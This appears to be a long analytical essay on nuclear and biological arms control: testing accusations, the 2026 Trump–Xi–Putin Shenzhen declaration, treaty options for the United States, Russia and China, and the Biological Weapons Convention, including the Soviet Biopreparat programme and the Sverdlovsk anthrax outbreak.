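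The United States has accused Russia of crossing this line. In its 2020 compliance report, however, it conceded that it did not know how many supercritical experiments Russia had conducted in 2019, "if any", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. The next year's report said more firmly that Russian experiments had created nuclear yield. Russia denies violating its obligations.

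Seismic stations can do little to settle this. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* recounts that the Soviet Union used to conduct small experiments in steel vessels that could contain a blast equivalent to 50 kilograms of TNT. Even without a vessel, the formula gives such a blast a magnitude of only about 1.2. Rusten proposes placing neutron detectors at the test sites, which could show whether a chain reaction had sustained itself. Like the covers on warheads under New START, the detectors might answer the question without revealing the weapon's design. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to its Nevada site, but Russia and China declined.

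The Washington Times (2026) reported Yeaw's argument that the United States is at an "intolerable disadvantage" if rivals conduct small tests while it keeps to zero yield. This seems exaggerated. The National Academies found that experiments that barely go supercritical help mainly with safety, computer models and some simple fission designs. Tests of 100 tons to one kiloton would be considerably more useful, since they could help a state improve its designs and build more compact warheads.

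### Threats to test again

In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions, smaller experiments or missile flights. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said within days that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Officials had certified weeks earlier that the arsenal did not need explosive tests, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

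President Putin told his military to prepare options for testing. His spokesman said Russia would keep its moratorium but would test if the United States did. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, warned in April 2026 of a spiral that might never stop, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

By October 2026 none of the three governments had announced a nuclear explosion. Under a Clinton-era directive, the United States would need six to ten months to prepare a basic test and two to three years for one with full instruments. Satellite images of Lop Nur show new tunnels and drilling rigs, and one analyst thinks two recent shafts are most likely for nuclear tests. But all three countries have expanded their test sites, and similar construction can support permitted experiments.

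On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The treaty allows such experiments, but Russia questioned similar ones in 2023 and 2024 because outsiders cannot easily confirm what exploded underground.

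### Why testing stopped

The United States and Russia have refrained from nuclear testing in large part because they don't need it. The Soviet Union conducted 715 tests, the last in 1990, and the United States conducted 1,054, the last in 1992. Both stopped before the treaty existed, and their tests had given them ample data for the computer models they now use. The US secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that explosive tests are unnecessary.

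China had conducted only 45 tests, with less advanced instruments, when it stopped in 1996. It had more to learn from further testing, and still does as it designs warheads for a growing arsenal. India and Pakistan stopped in 1998 after very few tests and without signing the treaty. Their restraint is better evidence for the norm, though fear of sanctions and of prompting rivals to test probably contributed. North Korea conducted six tests despite condemnation and sanctions.

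If the American accusation is true, China wanted the data enough to cheat but also wanted to avoid the consequences of testing openly. To hide the test, China would have had to keep it small, and so would not have obtained the data from a full-scale explosion. Rusten thinks China is extremely unlikely to be the first to end its moratorium while the United States and Russia observe theirs. An American test would give China a reason to test openly and at full scale. Rombach expects that China and Russia would learn more from renewed testing than the United States would.

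## Bringing China into nuclear limits

China has not openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1996, but it has never accepted a limit on how many warheads it may have. This matters more now that it has about 600 than it did when it had about 200. The United States wants China in the next nuclear treaty, China wants the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals first, and Russia wants Britain and France counted as well. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met as a group for the first time. They agreed to discuss nuclear risks, but not limits.

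### Five arsenals

Governments publish few of these figures, so outside researchers estimate them from satellite images, official statements and the amount of plutonium and uranium each country has probably produced. The estimates below are for early 2026 and come from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), who have since updated their page, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with bombers or other aircraft. The stockpile also includes warheads in storage, and the total also includes retired warheads not yet dismantled.

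| Country | Deployed | Stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| Britain | 120 | 225 | 225 |

The American figure for deployed warheads includes about 100 bombs in Europe. The American and Russian figures are both higher than they would be under New START, because they include all the weapons stored at bomber bases, while the treaty counts one for each bomber.

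China keeps almost all its warheads in storage, away from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 34 are deployed, but this figure is uncertain. It is based partly on American reports that a few mobile missile units may carry warheads during exercises and that a submarine on patrol may carry them too.

The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Its report of December 2025 said that the Chinese stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024, although production had slowed in 2024, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026). To go from 620 in January 2026 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add

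(1,000 − 620) / 5 = 76 warheads a year.

Kristensen and Korda think China added about 20 warheads in 2025. In July, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put the stockpile at about 600 warheads, with more in production. To meet the Pentagon's forecast, China would therefore have to return to nearly its 2020 to 2024 pace of about 100 a year. It could do so if it has enough plutonium and uranium, but outsiders do not know whether it does.

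China's launchers are easier to count than its warheads, and it has built them faster. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 it had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. A draft of the Pentagon report said that China had probably put more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields near the Mongolian border. The Chinese embassy in Washington answered that China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, as Avaz's *Kina gradi nuklearnu silu bez presedana, raspoređuje više od 100 raketa* reported.

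### What Washington, Beijing and Moscow want

The United States argues that a treaty with Russia alone no longer makes sense now that it has two large nuclear rivals. If the United States and Russia again limited themselves to 1,550 deployed warheads each, and China deployed 1,000, the United States would face 2,550 warheads with 1,550 of its own. A war with one rival might then leave it too weak to deter the other. The treaty would also stop it from adding warheads as China's arsenal grew. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called for a "new era" of arms control that includes China.

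But a country can deter its enemies with fewer warheads than they have, as long as enough would survive an attack to strike back, and American submarines at sea are very hard to find. The argument for matching enemies' arsenals also fits the 2030s better than 2026, when China has only a few dozen warheads deployed. If a new treaty with Russia ran for a few years, or allowed withdrawal on three months' notice as New START did, the United States could still respond to a large Chinese deployment.

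China says that Russia and the United States have a "special and primary" responsibility to reduce their stockpiles first, because Russia's is about seven times as large as China's and America's about six times. A freeze at today's numbers would make the gap permanent. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called it "unreasonable and unrealistic" to ask China to join three-way disarmament talks, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). China also has more to fear from inspections. Coe and Vaynman warn that inspectors learn how to attack what they inspect. This risk is greatest for a small arsenal, which is safer if an enemy cannot find it.

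Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese sources to argue that the size of China's nuclear force has followed its leaders' judgements about who their main adversary is. They built the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union, and in his account they are now following the same strategy against the United States. Many in Washington instead see the build-up as a rush to match the American arsenal. If Zhang is right, China could stop well short of 3,700 warheads. It would also be unlikely to stop just because Russia and the United States signed another treaty, since the number it wants depends on what American forces can do.

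Beijing has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 2025 it proposed, as a counter-offer, that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council do the same. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) notes that critics call this unenforceable and potentially counterproductive. Inspectors cannot verify a promise about a future decision. Storing warheads away from missiles gives some evidence of good faith, because a state would need time to prepare a first strike, but China may be moving away from that practice. The United States also keeps the option of striking first partly to protect its allies. These good reasons not to sign are weaker as reasons to refuse talks, where American officials could ask about China's new silos and submarine patrols.

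Russia says a new treaty must take account of Britain and France, which are American allies and have about 400 deployed warheads between them. If Russia and the United States each had 1,550, the three NATO countries together would have 1,950. Both European arsenals are likely to grow. Britain raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260 in 2021, and France plans two more squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft by 2035. The two governments reply that their arsenals are far smaller than Russia's, and China gives the United States much the same reply.

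The American and Russian demands also conflict with each other. Let U, R and C be the deployed warheads of the United States, Russia and China. If Washington insists on matching both its rivals and Moscow insists on matching all of NATO, then

U ≥ R + C and R ≥ U + 400.

Substituting the second condition into the first gives U ≥ U + 400 + C, which is impossible. Neither government has stated its demand this strictly, but one of them would have to accept being outnumbered on paper for the five countries to agree on warhead numbers.

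### From Geneva to Shenzhen

On 23 February 2026, less than three weeks after New START expired, American and Russian officials met in Geneva to discuss a multilateral treaty. The Americans planned a similar meeting with Chinese officials the next day, and had also spoken to Britain and France, according to Fakti.bg (2026), citing Reuters. China still refused to join three-way negotiations with the United States and Russia. Earlier that month, the United States had publicly accused China of a secret nuclear test, which probably made it harder to bring China into talks.

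Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for a little over an hour. The White House had said it expected no major breakthrough. Their declaration, printed in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, with nuclear weapons last, after reform of the United Nations, supplies of petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Hilotin's *'No winners in nuclear war'* (2026) points out that they did not say when, where or at what level the dialogue would take place.

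Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that Xi used his own remarks to propose regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. Neither proposal is in the declaration. Xi also called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, but President Jiang Zemin said almost the same in 1999, and China has never treated that goal as a reason to limit its own arsenal first.

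Reagan and Gorbachev used the sentence about nuclear war in a joint statement in Geneva on 21 November 1985. They signed the INF Treaty two years later, and START I followed in 1991. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* says the 1985 statement helped create the conditions for those treaties. It may have helped, but American and Soviet negotiators had already resumed talks on limits earlier that year. In 2026 no such talks accompanied the sentence.

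The five recognised nuclear powers had repeated the sentence in a longer, more specific statement in January 2022. According to the text in Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*, they also said that nuclear weapons should serve only to defend, deter aggression and prevent war, reaffirmed their duty under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate on disarmament, and said they wanted to avoid an arms race. The Shenzhen declaration contains none of these additions. But Russia invaded Ukraine the month after the 2022 statement, and the arms race has continued, so the stronger wording did not achieve much either.

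Daryl Kimball called the Shenzhen pledge "useful but woefully insufficient" in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He pointed out that the five powers have held a nuclear dialogue since 2010, without tangible results on arms control or disarmament. He also blamed Trump for letting New START expire without trying to negotiate a successor.

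The case for the dialogue is that China had not agreed to this format before. An analysis in the American magazine Responsible Statecraft, summarised by Lebanon24 (2026), described Beijing's willingness to discuss nuclear risks in a group of only the three largest powers as significant. American officials held arms control consultations with China in November 2023, but China suspended them in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing might find a dialogue that includes Russia a little harder to break off in the next dispute over Taiwan. The dialogue could also give Chinese officials practice in discussing their forces, the kind of practice American and Soviet officials gained over decades.

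Kimball's side of this argument seems the stronger for now, though both have a point. China agreed to discuss risks, as it was already willing to do in 2023, but it still refuses to discuss numbers. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the summit that the three countries would keep in touch at working level, The Korea Times reported. Kimball wrote in December that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China in any format, and none of the three governments appears to have announced a date for the dialogue. Anton Grishanov of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Inforos (2026) that the three might agree on non-proliferation for now, but that other subjects would require Britain and France.

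### Why one ceiling does not fit all three

The simplest three-way treaty would extend New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads to China. China has about 34 deployed warheads, so the treaty would let it deploy roughly 45 times as many. Even if China built up to the 1,000 warheads the Pentagon forecasts and deployed them all, it would still be 550 below the limit.

A common limit of 600 would be closer to the size of the Chinese stockpile. For the United States and Russia, it would mean a cut of

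(1,550 − 600) / 1,550 ≈ 61%

from the New START limit. China could meanwhile take almost all its warheads out of storage and deploy them. Washington and Moscow would be making the largest cuts in their deployed forces for decades while China's deployed force grew.

Limiting the whole stockpile would avoid this problem, because it would count stored warheads too. A common stockpile limit of 620 would hold China where it is, but Russia would have to give up 86% of its stockpile and the United States 83%. A stockpile limit would also be much harder to verify. Inspectors who opened Chinese missiles, as they did Russian ones under New START, would mostly find no warheads. They would have to count warheads in storage bunkers and look for undeclared bunkers.

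Separate ceilings could reflect the difference in size. The naval treaty signed at Washington in 1922 gave the United States, Britain and Japan battleship fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3. Applied to a limit of 1,550, the same ratio would give China

1,550 × 3/5 = 930 deployed warheads.

Under separate ceilings, China would have to accept in writing a lower limit than the United States and Russia, and the US Senate would have to approve a large increase in China's deployed force. Japan accepted a lower limit in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty but gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. A Chinese ceiling of a few hundred deployed warheads might win US approval more easily, but China would then want larger American and Russian cuts. The three countries could check separate ceilings much as New START inspectors checked a common one, although this would miss China's stored warheads.

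### Missile defence

Russia and China both worry that American missile defences could stop the few of their missiles that survived an American first strike. When Putin offered in 2025 to keep to the New START limits for another year, he asked the United States not to upset the nuclear balance, in particular by building up its missile defences. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile shield.

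Lower ceilings make this problem worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first strike destroys 90% of a country's warheads and the attacker's defences can stop another 40. The number that gets through is

0.1 × N − 40,

where N is the number of warheads before the attack. With 1,550 warheads, 115 get through. With 600, only 20 do. Cutting the ceiling by 61% therefore reduces the possible retaliation by 83%. A country with 400 warheads or fewer could not retaliate at all, which helps explain why China might build more even if it had no wish to match the United States.

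American officials have long said that US missile defences are meant to stop small attacks, such as one by North Korea. That reassurance is weaker now because Trump intends Golden Dome, the shield he announced in 2025, to stop attacks by large powers as well. No president wants to promise to leave American cities undefended, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. But a new treaty could cap large interceptors in silos, which satellites can count. Interceptors on ships would be harder to count because the ships' Mk-41 launchers can also hold cruise missiles.

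### Shorter-range weapons

Russia has about 1,794 non-strategic warheads, mostly for shorter-range missiles, aircraft, ships and air defence. They make up 41% of its stockpile, and New START counted none of them. The United States has about a tenth as many, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). Washington has wanted to limit these weapons for years, but Russia would probably ask the United States to remove its nuclear bombs from Europe in return.

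Russia says it keeps all its non-strategic warheads in central storage, so a limit on deployed weapons would not affect them. Counting launchers would not help much either, because the same aircraft and missiles can carry conventional weapons. To verify a limit on stored warheads, inspectors would need access to the bunkers, as they would in China. Kristensen and Korda cite a March 2026 State Department report that found no sign of a large increase in Russia's non-strategic warheads.

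China calls all its nuclear weapons strategic, while the US military considers China's medium- and intermediate-range missiles non-strategic. US intelligence estimates that China has about 550 intermediate-range DF-26 missiles, which can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead and reach American bases in the western Pacific. A treaty that covered only intercontinental missiles would leave out the DF-26. If the treaty counted every DF-26 as nuclear, China would have to use its quota on missiles that may carry conventional warheads.

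### A freeze

Kimball proposes that all five powers freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to their existing missiles and bombers. The United States and Russia would then be unable to load more warheads onto each missile, which is where analysts cited by The Washington Times (2026) think any increase in either arsenal would largely come from.

The three largest nuclear powers could draft a freeze quickly because they would not have to agree on what numbers would be fair. Satellites could detect new silos and submarines but not warheads added to existing missiles, so each country would have to trust the others' promises about warheads unless inspections resumed. China would probably refuse, because a freeze would hold its stockpile at about a sixth of the American one. The three countries would also dispute what a freeze means, because China may still have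 empty silos in its new fields, which it could fill under a freeze on silos but not under a freeze on missiles.

### A limit on launchers

A limit on missiles and bombers looks more promising. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis notes that China is unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, even if it loads every launcher it has. The European Council on Foreign Relations therefore suggests that China, the United States and Russia voluntarily promise to stay below 700. The United States and Russia each last declared fewer than 700, so no country would have to make cuts.

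Lewis's point holds for the next few years, but the limit might restrain China in the 2030s. James Adams, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that China had about 400 intercontinental missiles and could have 700 by 2035, according to UNIAN's *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал* (2026). If China put all 700 in launchers, its submarines and bombers would take it over the limit.

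Satellites can count silos and submarines without inspectors, but they cannot easily detect whether a silo holds a missile. The simplest solution is to count every silo as full. Mobile launchers are harder to count because they move and can be hidden. China could agree to display them to satellites on request, as the INF Treaty required. This would not require admitting foreign inspectors, but it would briefly reveal where some of the launchers were.

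A launcher limit would not cap warheads, however. Russia's 40 oldest heavy missiles can carry ten warheads each, or 400 in all, while 50 of its newer silo-based missiles carry one each, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The two groups would count as 40 and 50 towards the limit of 700. China can also fit several warheads to some missiles, though Kristensen and Korda do not think it has done so in its new silo fields.

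### A halt to fissile production

The five powers could also stop making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France say they have already stopped, but China has made no such declaration. A verified halt would cap China's build-up without a treaty that assigns China a lower number of weapons.

IAEA inspectors already know how to monitor enrichment and reprocessing plants, and could check that material from them did not go into weapons. Finding a secret plant would be harder, as it was in Iraq. Inspectors would also find it hard to establish how much material China had already produced, so they could not be sure exactly how many more warheads it could build.

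The main objection is that a halt would require the United States to give up almost nothing. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it stores about 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads, more than five for every warhead in its stockpile. China could reasonably ask the United States to put some of that material beyond military use first. Pakistan has also long blocked negotiations at the Conference on Disarmament on a treaty open to all countries.

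### Warning of missile launches

The easiest agreement to reach would be one to give notice of missile tests. Russia already has such agreements with both the United States and China. The United States and China have none with each other, but China voluntarily warned Washington before its missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and in July 2026, when a submarine-launched missile flew more than 7,200 kilometres.

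Each country could largely verify a launch-notification agreement for itself, because satellites and radars would detect an unannounced long-range launch within minutes. The agreement would not require inspectors or oblige China to disclose how many missiles it has. It would reduce the danger that one side mistakes a test for an attack.

China could also set up a round-the-clock office like the risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. In September 2001 the United States used the link between the centres to reassure the Kremlin that its forces' higher alert was not aimed at Russia. Xi's proposal for crisis communication suggests he might agree, although Beijing has rejected calls for new notification agreements. Washington and Moscow could find out whether he would by offering him a draft text and a date for the first test of the line.

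## The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet violation

In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. States have already promised this for biological weapons, which use living organisms or their toxins to cause disease or death. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 makes no exception for great powers, and 189 states had joined it by December 2025, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). But it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write the ban and then broke it on a huge scale. Other governments could prove little until Soviet scientists began to talk about the program.

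### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. More than 40 states joined with reservations, usually keeping the right to retaliate in kind, so in practice the protocol was a promise not to use the weapons first. In 1938 the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said publicly that his country still adhered to it but was "fully prepared" to use such weapons on an aggressor's soil. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the Kremlin thought this a gross indiscretion. The protocol did not forbid the Soviet weapons programme, which a secret decree had set up in 1928, but Moscow wanted to appear interested only in defence.

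On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme and limited work to defence. Biological weapons added little to an arsenal that already included nuclear ones, and they might give a poorer country a cheap way to kill on a large scale. The United States therefore stood to gain if nobody made them. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped this demand in 1971.

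The Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. The United States could accept a treaty without inspections fairly easily, because it had already given up biological weapons and could rely on its nuclear forces to deter an attack. This fits the suggestion that governments will sign a ban they cannot verify when they see little use for the weapon. The Soviet Union was an exception, since it signed the treaty while expanding its programme.

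### What the parties promised

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) bars the parties from ever making, storing or obtaining biological agents or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people from it, justifies both the type and the amount. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. The article does not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons, but the parties have since agreed that using them would break the treaty, because a state cannot use a weapon without possessing it.

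Article II gave the original parties nine months to destroy their weapons or convert them to peaceful purposes, so the Soviet Union had until the end of 1975. Article V requires the parties to consult each other and cooperate in solving any problems that arise, but it does not oblige them to admit visitors.

Under Article VI, a party can complain to the UN Security Council, supplying all possible evidence, and every party must cooperate if the Council investigates. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. Those members include the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (now Russia), which drafted most of the treaty and keep its official documents.

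Article X gives the parties a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology. This can conflict with Article III, which forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons, because the same equipment can serve both purposes. At talks in Geneva in August 2026, some governments wanted easier access to biological technology and others wanted to protect their right to refuse exports, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

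### A ban by purpose

Article I of the Convention covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production" instead of listing forbidden organisms, so it applied to genetically engineered organisms before anyone had made them. A list written in 1972 would soon have been out of date, because scientists developed the main techniques of genetic engineering over the next few years. A state could then have altered a listed organism and argued that the result was a new one.

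A ban by purpose is much harder to enforce. Suppose inspectors visit a military laboratory that holds anthrax bacteria, has tanks for growing them and keeps its work secret. A weapons laboratory would look like this, but so might one developing a vaccine for soldiers. Suppose also that one such laboratory in 100 works on weapons, and that these signs appear at 90% of the weapons laboratories and 5% of the innocent ones. The chance that a laboratory showing the signs is guilty is then

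0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, one missile of a banned type was enough to prove a violation. Inspectors of biological laboratories also cannot use the IAEA's method of weighing the nuclear material that enters and leaves a plant, because bacteria multiply and a laboratory can replace whatever it removes.

In 2001 journalists revealed secret American biodefence projects that came close to the Convention's limits, and diplomats said that the United States had left them out of its annual declarations. The American government maintained that the work was defensive. Other governments could not check this by inspecting the equipment, because the work's legality depended on how the scientists intended to use the results.

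### The Soviet programme

Zilinskas estimates that the Soviet leadership decided on a new programme, based on genetic engineering, between 1969 and 1971, about the time that Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. In 1973, a year after signing the Convention, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Besides five military sites, nearly 50 institutes and production plants worked on biological weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

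The Soviet programme used its civilian cover to take advantage of the convention's purpose test. A drug company has good reasons to own fermenters and study dangerous diseases, so a satellite photograph of a Biopreparat plant could not prove a violation. The cover also gave the programme access to scientists and equipment that a purely military organisation would have found harder to obtain.

Much about the programme is still unknown because the Soviet documents remain classified and the military officers who ran it have either kept silent or denied its purpose. Most of the evidence comes from civilian scientists who were not cleared to know what the leadership discussed.

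### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg. When reports reached the Western press the following year, American intelligence agencies re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the time. According to the National Security Archive, they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and learned that the defence minister had visited the city.

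Soviet officials said that people had caught the disease from infected livestock, mostly by eating contaminated meat. The claim had some basis, since anthrax had occurred among the region's animals since before 1917. In 1988 two Soviet doctors presented the official account in the United States, describing 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal. Some of the American scientists who heard them found the account plausible but thought it needed more evidence.

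One of those scientists, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, got permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk in 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his team reconstructed the outbreak from the names on graves, pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies, interviews with survivors and relatives, and a list of the dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate their families.

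In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) mapped where 66 of the victims had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of them had probably been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

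The date came from five victims who neither lived nor regularly worked in the strip. They had attended daytime army reserve classes there that week, starting on Monday 2 April. Records from the city's airport show that the wind blew along the strip for most of that Monday. For the rest of April, it came from that direction in fewer than 2% of the readings. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after that Monday.

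Contaminated meat could not easily explain this pattern, because shoppers would have carried it home in every direction. The autopsies also showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Meselson's team could not explain why nobody under 24 was among its cases, but the agreement between the map, the wind and the dates far outweighs this gap and shows that the bacteria escaped into the air from the military site.

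The study did not establish what the laboratory had been doing. Officials there had told the Russian press that they were developing a better vaccine and knew of no leak. Meselson and colleagues proved there had been a leak, but the work would have been legal if its purpose was to develop a vaccine. Fifteen years after the deaths, the best available forensic evidence had located the source but could not prove a violation of Article I.

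### Defectors, a confession and the visits

The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Convention in a report to Congress in January 1984, but it did not file a complaint with the Security Council. The accusation became much harder to dismiss in late 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with what Pasechnik had revealed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account.

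Gorbachev let an American and British team visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The governments had spent months negotiating the size of the team, the length of the visits and the meaning of "site", which gave the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts still refused to show parts of the main research building.

In April 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered it to end. The next month a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause" of the Sverdlovsk deaths. Yeltsin had been the local Communist Party chief in 1979, so he was well placed to know about the outbreak. But the official he had put in charge of biological disarmament soon said he doubted that the anthrax had come from the military site.

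In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on a plan for visits. Russia said it had stopped offensive research and would halve its military biology staff. It promised access to non-military sites at any time. The three governments agreed only to discuss mutual visits to military sites, on condition that confidential information was respected (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

The visits to military sites never took place. UK minister Tony Lloyd later told Parliament that the officials responsible had met twice, in London in April 1994 and in Moscow that September, and had discussed a "rules of the road" document for such visits. They did not reach agreement, and Russia kept its military institutes closed.

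Part of the difficulty was the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Even an innocent military institute has something to hide, since visitors could learn which diseases its country's soldiers are protected against. But Russia also refused to give a full account of the old programme, though it could have done so without letting anyone in. The United States and Britain probably avoided pressing harder because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev and then Yeltsin.

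### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the United States was cheating too. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for more than a decade, conclude that this false belief may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Convention gave Moscow no right to inspect American laboratories, so Soviet officials could not test the belief. But officials whose budgets depended on an American threat had a strong incentive to see one. The Soviet programme was also four decades older than Nixon's decision, so the belief probably explains the programme's size better than its existence.

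Moscow also ran very little risk of punishment. If the chance of proof was 10% and other states would have responded effectively one time in five, the chance of being caught and punished was 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%, far below the 20% needed to deter cheating when the gain is 10 and the loss is 40. The Soviet veto on the Security Council made an effective response even less likely. But low risk cannot fully explain the violation. Moscow must also have wanted the weapons, since the United States could have hidden a programme too and chose not to have one.

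Much of that demand came from Soviet institutions. Under Stalin, the biologist Trofim Lysenko had suppressed genetics, and by about 1970 Soviet biology was far behind the West. In Zilinskas's account, scientists "play the military card", offering the armed forces new weapons to get money and permission for genetic engineering. According to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised Soviet weapons projects from building the factories to finishing the weapon, also oversaw the biological weapons programme.

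This explanation of how the programme began seems the most convincing, although the sources are biased towards it. The people who talked were mostly scientists, who knew their own reasons better than the Politburo's. The leaders may have seen an advantage in being the only great power with biological weapons after Nixon gave them up.

### Current accusations

The parties have exchanged information on their laboratories every year since 1987, as a political commitment. Just over 110 of the 186 parties submitted a report for 2024. The United States judges other countries' compliance, partly from secret intelligence. The State Department (2025) accused four states, with different degrees of confidence.

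| State | American finding | The state's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme; violates the Convention | The Soviet programme was purely defensive |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme; violates the Convention | Nothing to report, in its only submission, from 1990 |
| China | Toxin research raises concern; unclear whether it eliminated an old programme | Complies and never had an active programme |
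| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | No biodefence programme, only "some defensive studies" |

The United States believes that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would mean that it broke the treaty after joining in 1984. China denies this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. The State Department admits that, in Iran's case, it has difficulty telling permitted medical and defensive research from banned work.

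The charge against Russia is the most serious. The United States first said explicitly in April 2021 that Russia had a current offensive programme, but did not raise this formally under the Convention, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. The published US evidence includes expensive renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that worked on weapons in Soviet times. Russia has never listed its defence ministry's biological sites in its annual reports. This secrecy and the Soviet record make the accusation credible, but a country improving its defences would also renovate its laboratories, and the rest of the evidence is classified.

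Russia in turn accuses the United States of running military laboratories in Ukraine, which Ukraine denies. In 2022 Russia became the only state ever to use Article VI, but the Security Council rejected its proposal for an investigation that November. The UN had said in March that it had no information about any such violation. In September 2026 Kommersant, quoting RIA Novosti, reported Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov's complaint that neither the United States nor Ukraine had answered Russia's questions. Russian media also point to material that Tulsi Gabbard, the departing US intelligence chief, released in June on some 40 American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Research on pathogens is legal if its purpose is peaceful, so the number of laboratories does not show a violation.

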